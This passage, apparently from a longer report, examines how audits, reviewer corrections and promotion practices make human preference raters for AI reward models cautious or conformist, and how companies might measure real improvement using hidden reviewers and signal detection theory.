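| A better (+2) | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| A slightly better (+1) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Tie (0) | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B slightly better (−1) | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Here only the most forgiving rule rewards a tie. A company might adopt that rule to avoid punishing raters for small differences in preference strength, and end up rewarding them for marking close calls as ties.

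The rule doesn't favor ties on every item. If reviewers split between +2 and −2, a tie always fails. When opinions are more spread out, a weak preference can be safest. Suppose the rater thinks A is better (+2) and expects 10 percent of reviewers to say +3, 25 percent +2, 25 percent +1, 15 percent a tie, 15 percent −1 and 10 percent −2. Her honest label would pass 60 percent of the time, a tie 55 percent, and "A slightly better" (+1) 65 percent.

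Linacre (1998), in *Rating, Judges and Fairness*, described a common system for judging essays and performances. Two judges rate everything, a third steps in when they differ by more than one point, and the organizers may remove judges who disagree too much. He argued that judges then learn an unwritten rule, "when in doubt, avoid extreme categories", because two judges who both stay near the middle will rarely be more than a point apart. Their agreement makes the ratings look more reliable than they are, he added, but he offered no data on how often judges avoid extremes. If preference raters did the same, a project's agreement rate could rise without anyone reading the responses more carefully.

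### What fear adds

Even a calm rater has an incentive to choose a tie. In the earlier model of reviewer prediction, a 15 percent chance of an audit and a $2 cost per miss weren't enough to make the rater give up her own view, which was worth 10 cents to her. In the tolerance-band example, with the same audit rate and cost, a tie raises her chance of passing an audit by 50 percentage points. That saves her 15 cents on average, more than the 10 cents she gives up, so she chooses the tie. She may also feel that a tie is less dishonest than choosing B.

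A calm rater marks a tie instead of her honest answer only when she expects real disagreement. If she thinks 90 percent of reviewers will say +1 and 10 percent −1, a tie gains her only 3 cents, so she gives her honest answer. If she is so frightened that a miss feels like losing $10, the same tie gains her 15 cents. Overestimating the chance of disagreement has the same effect. Fear can therefore make a rater cautious even on items she can judge well, as well as on close calls. Her fear isn't always irrational, since nearly a third of the data workers in the union survey had been suspended.

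Raters who dislike risk are also more drawn to a label that is sure to pass an audit. In *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), a survey of Mechanical Turk workers, respondents preferred reliable, reasonable payments to uncertain, very high ones. The finding is about pay, but the same attitude probably extends to labels.

### Examiners who crowd toward the middle

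Exam researchers have a name for scores that cluster around the middle of the scale: central tendency, or centrality. Leckie and Baird (2011), in *Rater effects on essay scoring*, analyzed it alongside changes in examiners' severity. Eckes and Jin (2021), in *Measuring Rater Centrality Effects in Writing Assessment*, estimated it for specialists who scored essays in a German test for foreign university applicants. The examiners had training, and someone monitored whether they followed the scoring guidelines. They gave each essay one of four scores on several criteria. The model is

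ln(P(k) / P(k−1)) = θ − β − α − ωτ(k)

where P(k) is the chance that an essay gets score k, θ is the writer's ability, β is the difficulty of the criterion, and α is the examiner's severity. The threshold τ(k) sets how hard it is to move up from score k − 1 to score k. The examiner's centrality weight, ω, multiplies the thresholds. A weight above 1 makes the lowest threshold easier to pass and the highest one harder, so more essays end up with the two middle scores.

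The weights ranged from 0.69 to 1.44 among the 18 examiners in the first study and from 0.80 to 1.32 among the 12 in the second. Two examiners in the first study were about equally severe but had weights of 1.27 and 0.82. If an equally severe examiner with a weight of 1 would give an essay the top score about half the time, then by the formula the examiner with a weight of 1.27 would do so about 29 percent of the time, and the one with a weight of 0.82 about 62 percent.

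Such differences had a modest effect on the results. When Eckes and Jin took centrality into account, the 307 examinees in the first study moved four places in the ranking on average, and the 206 in the second moved three and a half. If a course admitted only the top 20 in the first study, ignoring centrality would exclude three of the best-qualified applicants.

The researchers set the average weight to 1, so the weights only show which examiners give marks closer to the middle than their colleagues do. If monitoring had made all of the examiners cautious, the weights could look the same. The study also didn't test why examiners differed, and habit could explain the differences as well as fear could.

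Examiners can also change how they use a scale while they work. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, studied the scoring of the 2002 Advanced Placement English Literature exam for American high school students. During the scoring, some raters' accuracy changed, while others changed how they used the scale's categories. The changes in category use weren't necessarily moves toward the middle, though, and may have had nothing to do with fear.

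The experiment closest to audit feedback had an inconclusive result. In *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items* (2001), Hoskens and Wilson gave feedback on essay scoring to group leaders, who interpreted it and passed it on to the raters. Over five periods, the raters' severity drifted toward the average, but the planned comparison with a control condition failed, so the feedback may not have been the cause. The drift also doesn't necessarily mean that raters were avoiding high and low scores, since a harsh rater can become less harsh without doing so.

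Monitoring can also push raters away from the middle of the scale. An AP Literature essay reader wrote in Inside Higher Ed that leaders strongly encouraged readers to "use the range of scale", since bunched scores don't look good statistically. Senior reviewers on the Polish *PLLuM* project looked out for frequent ties. A rater who fears such checks might protect herself by recording a few strong preferences she doesn't hold.

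### Workers who avoid risky tasks

On Mechanical Turk, a company can reject finished work without paying for it or giving a reason. A rejection also lowers the worker's approval rate, which can disqualify them from other tasks. *Taking a HIT* (McInnis, Cosley and colleagues, 2016) analyzed 1,092 comments that 391 American workers posted about the platform's terms, 437 of which were about rejection.

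Workers said they avoided companies that were new to the platform or had no reviews from other workers. They preferred short, concrete tasks with clear standards, because a rejection wastes more time after 25 minutes of work than after two. One worker used a character counter to write 50 characters more than the minimum. Like the rater who chooses the response with more facts, this worker relied on something a checker could count. Another said that many workers spend much of their time researching how to avoid unfair rejections.

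Turkopticon, a site where workers review the companies that post tasks, argued in a petition that new companies would get their work done faster if workers no longer feared mass rejections. This is a campaign's prediction, but it fits what workers told McInnis and colleagues.

The comments are good evidence that fear of rejection affects which tasks people choose, but poor evidence of how common this is, because the researchers had asked for comments on specific topics, and 303 of the 437 comments were on two topics about rejected work. The study also relied on what workers said and didn't examine their labels.

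Preference raters can't always choose their tasks, but many can leave a project or skip an item. If careful raters skip hard comparisons, those comparisons will go to the raters who worry least about being marked wrong, including people who don't read the responses. This is an inference from how workers choose among whole tasks.

### Monitoring, fatigue and strain

The sidewalk study offers a hint of how monitoring affects labels. The group with pop-ups, nearly half of whom felt watched, placed far fewer labels than the control group. Caution can't explain much of the drop, because it was almost entirely in wrong labels, and people who had only become more hesitant should have left out many correct ones too.

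Labels can also bunch together because raters are tired. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) studied judges who scored search results for Microsoft's Bing on a 100-point scale. Microsoft trained these judges, paid them by the hour and audited them continually. Even so, during a working session, the gap between one score and the next shrank by about 1.6 points per 100 labels. Scores also drifted upward by about 1 point an hour, and judges spent less time on each label. Scores varied with the time of day too. They were almost 2 points above average at 2 p.m. and much lower than average between 2 and 6 a.m.

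Thomas and colleagues think fatigue is the most likely reason, because a tired judge finds it easier to assume a document is adequate than to check it. A company that sees more ties late in a shift should consider fatigue before blaming fear of audits.

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose a way to test whether strain affects preference raters' labels, but they don't measure an effect. They hypothesize that raters under sustained stress come to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional acknowledgment and unconditional validation, which would be a change in what they prefer rather than a tendency to mark more ties. They acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling.

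In this model, a fraction f of the labels comes from raters under strain, which raises their chance of preferring a certain kind of response by δ. The average preference then shifts by f × δ. In a hypothetical case where strain affects 20 percent of labels and raises that chance by 15 percentage points, the overall shift is 3 points. Hiring more raters under the same conditions won't remove this shift.

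The planned pilot study wouldn't settle whether strain changes labels either. It would take three versions of one open model from successive stages of training, give each 200 prompts, and measure how emotional their answers are. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that linking any pattern to raters' stress would require data on the raters or a controlled experiment. Such an experiment could also test for caution by counting ties and weak preferences on the same comparisons with and without a threat of removal.

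### How caution weakens the training signal

A reward model turns the share of raters who prefer a response into a difference in scores. If a share p prefers A, the model fits the data best with a score gap of

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Solving the preference probability formula from the first section for the gap gives 1.73 when 85 percent of raters prefer A. If caution cuts that share to 65 percent, the gap falls to 0.62, a little more than a third of its former size.

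Ties could cause a fall that large if the company counts each one as half a vote for A and half for B, and if about 57 percent of raters choose a tie regardless of which response they prefer. The table shows how the same proportion of ties affects weaker and stronger preferences.

| Honest share preferring A | Honest gap | Share after ties | Gap after ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 54% | 0.17 |
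| 85% | 1.73 | 65% | 0.62 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 71% | 0.90 |

Ties shrink the gap most for the strongest preferences. Without ties, the gap for a near-unanimous preference is 2.6 times the gap for an 85 percent preference. With ties, it is only 1.4 times as large, so the reward model distinguishes serious faults from mild ones less reliably. This assumes that raters choose ties indiscriminately, as badly frightened people might. Calm raters who use ties only on close calls would shrink the large gaps less.

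The language model's training uses these gaps. In the idealized version that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use, training multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by e^(gap/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the model starts out equally likely to write either response. After training, when it writes one of the two, it writes A 97 percent of the time if the gap is 1.73 and 78 percent of the time if the gap is 0.62. The company could lower the penalty to compensate, but that would also increase the effect of any other errors in the reward model.

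The harm from cautious labels depends on the form the caution takes and on how the company processes the labels. Changing "A better" to "A slightly better" does no harm if the company records only which response was preferred, as many projects have done. If the company discards ties, it has less data, and the remaining labels may come from unusually confident raters. Choosing the response with more facts when the other is better does more harm than a weaker preference or a tie, because it pushes the gap between the two responses in the wrong direction instead of toward zero.

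Developers of essay-scoring software have a similar problem because they also train their systems on human ratings. *The Influence of Rater Effects in Training Sets on the Psychometric Quality* (2018) studied severity and centrality in those ratings and noted that researchers rarely examine the quality of the ratings used for training.

### When a tie is the right answer

Some caution is justified. Two responses can be equally good, and a rater who is unsure about a medical question may be right to express only a weak preference. Overconfident labels also mislead a reward model. Suppose careful readers would split evenly between two responses. If raters have learned that reviewers dislike ties, and 80 percent of them choose the longer response, the reward model learns a gap of 1.39 between the two instead of zero.

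Even in the tolerance-band example, a tie is arguably a good description of the item. Reviewers were evenly split, so the right score gap for their tastes was zero, and a set of ties would produce the same gap. But a tie would be just as safe if 90 percent of reviewers said "A slightly better" and 10 percent said "B slightly better". The right gap would then be 2.20, but if all raters chose the tie for safety, their labels would still produce a gap of zero.

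## Conformity to senior raters' taste

Suppose both Berlin Wall responses have the right date again. When a project begins, about a third of its raters prefer the short answer. A year later, nearly everyone chooses the long one, which the reviewers have preferred all along. Reviewers may have persuaded some raters, who now think the long answer is better for a twelve-year-old. Other raters may still prefer the short one but choose the long one to protect their scores. Or the company may have removed raters who kept choosing the short answer and promoted those who chose the long one, without anyone changing their mind.

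All three routes produce the same labels, but some are harder to undo than others. If the company stopped auditing, the raters who had only been complying could go back to giving their own opinions. But the raters it had persuaded would keep choosing the long answer, and ending the audits wouldn't bring back the raters it had removed.

### How a correction becomes the rater's own opinion

*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* contains a good example of persuasion. For this study, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang spent several weeks at two image-labeling companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia. A reviewer in Buenos Aires, whom they call Elisabeth, described a project where she had been entirely sure of her interpretation until the client said it was wrong. She concluded that "I had been wrong all along", rather than that she and the client saw the images differently. Her job was to confirm or correct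 other people's labels, so she presumably passed the client's view on to them.

At both companies, opinions were mostly passed down the hierarchy. In Buenos Aires, a question that a reviewer couldn't answer went to a team leader, then a quality analyst, and finally the client. In Sofia, managers called people in for "alignment meetings" when their labels were inconsistent. The founder said the aim was to standardize everyone's understanding.

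Annotators on one project in Sofia labeled faces by sex, age group and ethnicity. When an interviewer told the project's manager, Ali, that she would have trouble telling whether someone was over 65, he zoomed in on the skin around a person's eyes and said, "Everything is clear!" No annotator had asked him any questions about the project. Miceli and colleagues interpret this as naturalization, the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term for how people come to see an arbitrary classification as obvious. A preference rater might similarly forget that "longer answers are better for children" is an opinion, though this is an inference from image labeling.

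The interviews can't fully separate persuasion from pressure. The founder in Sofia suggested whom to interview, and workers who depend on a company have a reason to call its labels obvious. Several workers also spoke too little English to explain their views in depth. The researchers didn't compare anyone's labels before and after a correction. They acknowledge that the hierarchy also helped workers, who felt overwhelmed when a client left them to invent their own categories.

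The business expert at Outlier evidently wasn't persuaded, since they appealed and complained that the company called subjective projects objective. Presenting taste as fact probably works better on newcomers, because they have less reason to doubt the reviewer.

### When people know what their audience thinks

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on how people's judgments change when they expect to justify them to someone else. People who know their audience's view tend to shift toward it, while those who don't know it tend to think more self-critically, but only under certain conditions. Lerner and Tetlock also asked whether accountability changes how people think or only what they say they think.

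Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about affirmative action, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Some expected their answers to stay anonymous, while others expected to justify them to a liberal, a conservative or someone whose views they didn't know. Half of the participants listed their private thoughts before stating their opinions, and the other half afterward.

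The table gives average opinions on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher scores are more liberal. It also shows how complex people's thoughts were, on a separate 1-to-7 scale. People who saw only one side of an issue scored 1, and those who weighed several considerations against each other scored higher.

| Expected audience | Opinion, thoughts listed first | Opinion, thoughts listed after | Complexity, thoughts listed first | Complexity, thoughts listed after |
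|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.64 | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Unknown views | 4.68 | 4.50 | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 5.49 | 4.71 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 4.37 | 4.67 | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Opinions moved toward the audience only when people had listed their thoughts first. This suggests that participants imagined how the other person saw the issue and adopted some of that view, rather than shifting automatically as the researchers had expected. The shift became smaller, but didn't disappear, when the researchers accounted for the private thoughts people had listed. So part of it seems to have been a real change in thinking, and part may have been only a change in what people were willing to say. However, even the private thoughts could have been rehearsals for the conversation.

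People who expected an audience with unknown views had the most complex thoughts, again only if they listed their thoughts before stating an opinion. Once they had stated an opinion, expecting to justify it made their thoughts simpler, because they looked for reasons they were right. A preference rater who has to defend a label she has already submitted may also look for arguments in its favor instead of reconsidering it.

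Accounts of the conditions for self-critical thinking differ slightly. City Ethics' *Summer Reading*, which draws on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, lists three: people learn that they will be accountable before they form an opinion, they don't know the audience's views, and they believe the audience is well informed and interested in accuracy. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said people must also respect the audience and feel no pressure to justify what they have said or done before. He added most forms of accountability don't improve judgment.

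An audit can meet these conditions at first. New raters know that someone will check their work but not what that person likes. As the reviewer corrects them on matters of taste, they learn more about what the reviewer likes and have less need to consider what a critic with a different taste might say. The business expert at Outlier also had little reason to think the reviewer was well informed. These are inferences, since the participants in the 1989 experiment expected to discuss politics with another participant, who couldn't take away their jobs.

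People at work can respond to an audience in a similar way. In *Do the Right Thing* (Brown, 1999), staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could encourage them to emphasize what was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

### Raters without a settled taste

A reviewer can change a rater's taste only if the rater already had one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that preference labels often don't reflect a stable preference. Sometimes people answer without having an opinion, which survey researchers call a non-attitude, and sometimes they construct a preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind.

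The researchers looked for people who had contradicted themselves in PRISM, a dataset of scores for chatbot responses. They found 683 pairs of similar items scored by the same person, and in about 20 percent of them the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In 44 of these cases, the prompt and response were identical. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One person scored a chatbot's "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Because the researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, the cases don't show how often raters in general lack an opinion.

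Preferences can also depend on how the question is asked. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset, both by scoring each response separately and by choosing between the two. Counting "no preference" as a possible answer, a student's scores and choice agreed only 60 percent of the time. In 12 percent of cases, the student scored one response higher but chose the other.

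Raters who construct their preferences on the spot may be easy to influence. A reviewer who writes that the long answer is "more complete" makes completeness easier to think of on the next item, and the rater may then give it more weight. This is an inference, because neither study tested the effect of reviewers. Ghafouri and colleagues also think that many comparisons with clear quality differences reflect stable preferences. If one reviewer can easily influence a rater, the next may be able to do so just as easily, so the conformity might not last.

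If a rater had no preference, the correction hasn't destroyed any information about her taste. But her later labels will make the reviewer's taste look more popular than it is.

### How removal thins out a minority

Selection can make labels match reviewers' taste faster than persuasion can, even if no rater is easy to influence. Suppose a project has 100 careful raters. Thirty prefer concise answers and agree with reviewers on 70 percent of labels. The other 70 raters, like most of the reviewers, prefer fuller answers, and they agree with reviewers on 85 percent. The company audits 25 labels from each rater and removes anyone who scores below 80 percent.

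By the binomial calculation used earlier for scorecards, a rater who prefers concise answers has a 19 percent chance of staying after one window, and one who prefers fuller answers has an 84 percent chance. On average, about 6 of the 30 raters in the minority and 59 of the 70 in the majority remain, so the minority falls from 30 percent of the pool to 9 percent. After a second window, about 1 of the 30 and 49 of the 70 remain, and the minority is down to 2 percent.

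Hiring replacements doesn't fully solve the problem. If the company refills the pool to 100 after every window, and 30 percent of the newcomers always prefer concise answers, the minority eventually settles at about 8 percent of the refilled pool. Most of the newcomers who prefer concise answers leave at their first audit.

These removals can greatly change what the reward model learns. If everyone votes by taste on a comparison and 30 percent of the original pool would choose the concise response, the reward model would give the fuller one a lead of ln(70/30), or 0.85. After one window of removals, only 9 percent choose the concise response, and the lead grows to 2.31. Under the idealized training formula from the discussion of cautious labels, with the same penalty of 0.5, a language model that initially wrote each response equally often would end up writing the concise one about 16 percent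 of the time with the original pool and about 1 percent with the reduced one.

A company could judge raters by whether they agree with themselves, as Liu and colleagues suggest, but this may favor some opinions too. Ghafouri and colleagues examined a second dataset, PluriHarms, in which people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Part of the link may be mechanical, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict herself, but a company that kept only consistent raters would still have had a stricter pool.

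### One round of promotion

Promotion can strengthen this effect by changing who does the audits. Suppose the project starts with ten reviewers, two of whom prefer concise answers. Raters agree with reviewers who share their taste on 90 percent of labels and with the others on 65 percent. If each audited label goes to a reviewer at random, raters who prefer concise answers agree with reviewers 70 percent of the time (0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 65), and the rest agree 85 percent of the time, as in the example above.

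The company now needs ten more reviewers and promotes the raters with the best scores. About 18 of the raters who prefer fuller answers score at least 23 out of 25. The chance that any of the 30 who prefer concise answers scores that high is about one in four. The ten new reviewers will therefore almost certainly all prefer fuller answers, leaving two of the 20 reviewers who prefer concise ones.

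The company then hires another 100 raters with the original mix of tastes. The table shows how they would do under the old reviewers and the new ones.

| | Before promotion | After promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who prefer concise answers | 2 of 10 | 2 of 20 |
| Agreement rate of raters who prefer concise answers | 70% | 67.5% |
| Agreement rate of raters who prefer fuller answers | 85% | 87.5% |
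| Chance of staying, if the rater prefers concise answers | 19% | 13% |
| Chance of staying, if the rater prefers fuller answers | 84% | 92% |
| Minority's share of the 100 new raters after one window | 9% | 6% |

Raters with the majority taste now get better scores, although they judge the responses exactly as before. A manager could easily think the rise from 85 to 87.5 percent means training is working. The next people promoted will come from an even narrower group.

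Tetlock and Mellers (2011) mention a related danger in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, their chapter on intelligence analysts, which is that reviewers who are too alike in outlook may miss errors in draft reports. In preference rating, reviewers who all like full answers might be slow to notice padding.

It isn't clear how often vendors promote people for agreeing with reviewers. Most data workers in the survey by Communications Workers of America and its partners said they had no clear idea how to advance. A worker with a PhD was offered a promotion quickly, but said people were "randomly let go" whether or not they did a good job. Random promotions and dismissals wouldn't systematically favor one taste. The respondents had spent a median of only one year with their current employer, so many raters may leave before reviewers have much chance to persuade them.

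### Whether disagreement is worth keeping

The company may want some narrowing. A developer that offers one assistant to everybody has to decide how it should behave, and users may be confused if its style changes from one answer to the next. Raters are also a poor sample of users, so keeping the raters' varied tastes doesn't tell the company much about its users.

Tetlock and Mellers describe a similar choice in intelligence work. Analysts may become yes men if they depend entirely on politicians' approval, or ignore politicians' legitimate needs if they answer only to each other. Raters who followed only their own tastes could likewise ignore what a company legitimately wants.

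Others see disagreement as information about users. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that its value depends on the task. Disagreement about a plain fact usually means someone has made a mistake, but people who disagree about whether a remark is sexist may be drawing on different experiences and beliefs. They think a dataset should preserve that second kind of disagreement. They don't accept every label as equally valid, because people also misread subjective items or lose concentration.

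Kraus and Kroll warn against pursuing agreement for its own sake. They describe researchers who sorted television programs by how violent they were and focused on getting coders to agree. The coders did agree, but the results put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done. A preference project could similarly get its raters to agree on a standard that most users don't share.

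In the 720 comparisons that Dsouza and Kovatchev studied, two students gave the same answer 59 percent of the time, counting "no preference" as an answer, and chose opposite responses 19 percent of the time. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined to encourage a range of interpretations. A developer could say that the students needed a clearer standard, while someone interested in users' tastes could say that a clearer standard would have hidden real differences. But the students' own answers often changed with the format, so not all of those differences can have reflected settled tastes.

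The two positions call for different treatment of the rater who thinks a twelve-year-old will read only five sentences. If the company has decided that its assistant should give children fuller answers, the reviewer can fairly change the rater's label to "B better". The reviewer should tell her that this is the company's choice, so that she doesn't mistake it for a fact about children. If the company wants to learn what users like, the reviewer should correct her if she has misread a response but otherwise leave her label alone.

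Neither position justifies a correction that rests only on the reviewer's taste. The company loses the rater's opinion without getting a standard it has chosen. In the promotion example, eight of the first ten reviewers happened to like fuller answers, but nobody at the company had decided that fuller answers were better.

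## Measuring whether raters judge better or only agree more

Suppose raters' average agreement with reviewers rises from 72 to 84 percent in the year after a company starts sending audit feedback. The raters may be catching more errors. They may also be guessing what the reviewer likes or marking ties to be safe, or the company may have removed the lowest scorers. All of these would raise the agreement rate, so to tell them apart the company has to measure something else that they would affect differently.

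### A reviewer the rater never hears from

One way is to have two equally qualified reviewers, here called Ines and Marc, independently check the same sample of labels before the feedback starts and again some months later. Only Ines sends corrections, and the rater doesn't know that Marc is checking. The rater's agreement should rise with both reviewers if she has learned to judge better, but mostly with Ines if she has learned what Ines likes.

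| Rater's agreement with | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines, who sends the feedback | 72% | 84% | +12 points |
| Marc, who doesn't | 72% | 75% | +3 points |

In this invented case, 3 of the 12 points are shared with Marc and 9 are specific to Ines. Even the shared points reflect only weak support from Marc for the corrections. Suppose every label is either A or B, and the feedback changed the rater's answer on 12 of every 100 comparisons, each time to the one Ines wanted. For agreement with Marc to rise by 3 points, he must side with Ines on 7.5 of those 12 and with the rater's old answer on 4.5. He therefore agrees with 62.5% of the corrections, not far from the 50% expected by chance.

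We can't tell from the 9-point gain whether the rater is predicting Ines's judgments or has adopted her taste. Either way, the rater's score would lose most of that gain if Marc took over the audits.

A company would need to pool many raters to see this clearly. If each reviewer checked 400 labels in each period, the 95 percent margin of error would be about 6 points on the rise in agreement with Marc and up to about 8 points on the 9-point gap, even ignoring differences between raters.

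Psychologists ran a version of this test on people who recorded children's disruptive behavior. In *Measuring the Reliability of Observational Data* (1973), Romanczyk, Kent and colleagues had two assessors check the same observers at the same time, each using a slightly different version of the coding rules. Observers consistently agreed more with whichever assessor they knew was checking them. When they didn't know about the check, they agreed much less with both. They had evidently adjusted their standards to suit whoever they thought was checking, so Marc's checks are useful only if the rater doesn't know about them.

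The drop during secret checks also suggests that people take less care when they think nobody is looking. Reid (1970), *Reliability assessment of observation data*, had found the same effect, with accuracy falling markedly for every observer. Taplin and Reid (1973), *Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence On Observer Reliability*, then trained 18 students to code the behavior of families on videotape. Agreement with a fixed answer key fell by an average of 16 percent once training ended. Students who were told when spot checks would happen did better in the checked sessions than just before or after them. Another group expected checks on a random fifth of their work, much as in an audit, and their agreement also dropped. With only six students in each group, the study could easily have missed a benefit from random checks.

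Taplin and Reid also found that students trained by a professor matched the answer key less often than students trained by either of two graduate students. They attributed this to the professor's status, but the two graduate students had written the answer key, so their students may simply have learned their own trainer's standard for coding.

### When both reviewers share a bias

Agreement with Marc is weaker evidence if he and Ines trained together. In *A Comparison of Two Training Procedures for Maintaining Inter-Rater Reliability* (Wildman, 1974), 16 students worked in pairs to code disruptive behavior in a nursery school. One graduate student trained four of the pairs, and the other four worked out their own interpretation of the rules. Both groups averaged 66 percent agreement, but the group with a trainer recorded significantly more disruptive behavior. Their shared training had probably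 changed what they counted as disruptive, and their agreement rate did not show the change.

The company can guard against a shared bias by adding comparisons with checkable facts, such as the Berlin Wall pair in which one response has the wrong date. It scores the rater's choices on these pairs against the facts instead of a reviewer's choices. If the rater agrees more with Ines and Marc but catches no more wrong dates than before, she may only have learned a taste that both reviewers share.

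Some of the errors should be in confident prose. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked online workers to mark errors in model responses. Models had written some of these responses under hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error. The workers missed many factual errors, and they missed more of them in assertive responses. Carelessness probably doesn't explain this, because workers passed more than 97 percent of the attention checks in a similar task by the same researchers. If reviewers have the same weakness, Ines and Marc could both accept a confident falsehood and mark down the rater who looked it up.

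### Errors caught and false alarms

Signal detection theory offers a way to separate a rater's ability from her willingness to object. It suits yes/no questions such as "Does this response contain an error?" The hit rate, H, is the share of faulty responses that the rater flags. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound responses that she flags. Two numbers follow from them:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

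c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The theory assumes the rater flags a response when she finds the evidence of an error strong enough. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains, d′ is the distance between the evidence from faulty and sound responses, measured in units of its spread, and c is the position of her threshold for flagging relative to the midpoint between the two. A rater who can't tell faulty responses from sound ones has a d′ of 0. A positive c means she is reluctant to flag.

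Suppose a rater's results change like this after several months of feedback:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, H | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| False-alarm rate, F | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| d′ | 1.37 | 1.34 |
| c | −0.16 | 0.28 |

She raises fewer false alarms but also misses more errors. Her d′ stays near 1.35, so she has become more cautious about flagging and no more able to spot errors. (A rater who fears missing a safety problem would move the other way, toward a negative c.)

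Her score can still improve considerably. The next table shows her share of correct answers in batches with different proportions of faulty responses.

| Responses with an error | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 72% | 79% |
| 50% | 75% | 74% |
| 80% | 78% | 69% |

If one response in five has an error, she gains 7 points without any improvement in ability, even though the company scores her against the truth.

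The calculation needs errors that the company has planted or verified. If the reviewer's verdicts stand in for the truth, d′ measures only how well the rater separates responses the reviewer would flag from those the reviewer would pass. The calculation also needs many items. With 100 faulty and 100 sound responses in each period, the change in c would be 0.44, give or take 0.27. The change in d′ would be close to zero, give or take 0.54, so the company couldn't rule out a real improvement. In a small sample, H or F can be exactly 0 or 1, which makes z infinite. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* applies a standard fix, replacing 0 with 0.5/N and 1 with 1 − 0.5/N, where N is the number of items behind that rate.

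A preference project could adapt the method to look for a bias toward longer responses. On comparisons where one response has a clear factual error, H would be how often the rater picks the longer response when it is the accurate one, and F how often she picks it when it contains the error. If the corrections had only made her favor longer responses, c would fall while d′ stayed the same. The method doesn't work on pure matters of taste, because they have no right answer from which to calculate H and F.

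Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, point out that a change in c can also come from a shift in how convincing all the items seem, not only from a shift in the threshold. After months of corrections about wrong dates, for example, a rater might find every date suspicious. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham also recommend collecting answers on a rating scale. Researchers can then calculate hits and false alarms at each point on the scale without assuming, as d′ requires, that the evidence is equally spread out for both kinds of item.

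### What signal detection has found

Feedback often changes people's thresholds more than their ability. *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) analyzed a task close to paid labeling, in which 803 people used a labeling app to classify pictures of skin lesions as melanomas or harmless moles. Each batch of 80 pictures contained either 20 or 50 percent melanomas. In some batches, people learned after each picture whether they were right. With feedback, they were more reluctant to report a melanoma when melanomas were rare. Their ability to tell melanomas from moles, measured by d′, differed little between batches.

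The shift lasted into the next batch, even when people started that batch more than two hours later, and didn't fade as they worked through it. Batches without feedback had no clear effect on the next one. Wolfe suggests that when melanomas are rare, most mistakes are false alarms, so people respond to the feedback by reporting fewer melanomas. Similarly, if faulty responses are rare, most corrections to a preference rater may be for false alarms, and the rater may start letting errors through.

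Feedback can shift the threshold even when it is false. In *The effects of false feedback on state memory distrust* (2025), researchers misled some participants about how they had done on a memory test. Participants who were told they had claimed to recognize things they hadn't seen became more reluctant to report recognizing anything. Their average threshold (c) on the next test was 0.40, compared with 0.16 for people who got no feedback. Participants who were told they had missed things became less reluctant, with an average c of −0.15.

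Feedback sometimes improves people's judgment. In *Diagnostics and Training of Affordance Perception in Healthy Young Adults*, ten people got feedback on their judgments of whether they could reach an object. Their false alarms fell while their hits stayed about the same, so d′ rose. A control group showed no such change. By contrast, *Soccer Offside Judgments in Laypersons with Different Types of Static Displays* reports a lower d′ with feedback (1.93) than without it (2.25) and no significant difference in c, although the participants with and without feedback came from separate experiments.

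*Prolonged visual perceptual changes induced by short-term dyadic training* shows both effects in the same 20 people. They first practiced sorting visual patterns into two categories with accurate feedback on their errors, and became better at telling the patterns apart. Then they spent 90 minutes getting feedback from a partner who drew the line between the categories in a different place, and their own line moved toward the partner's.

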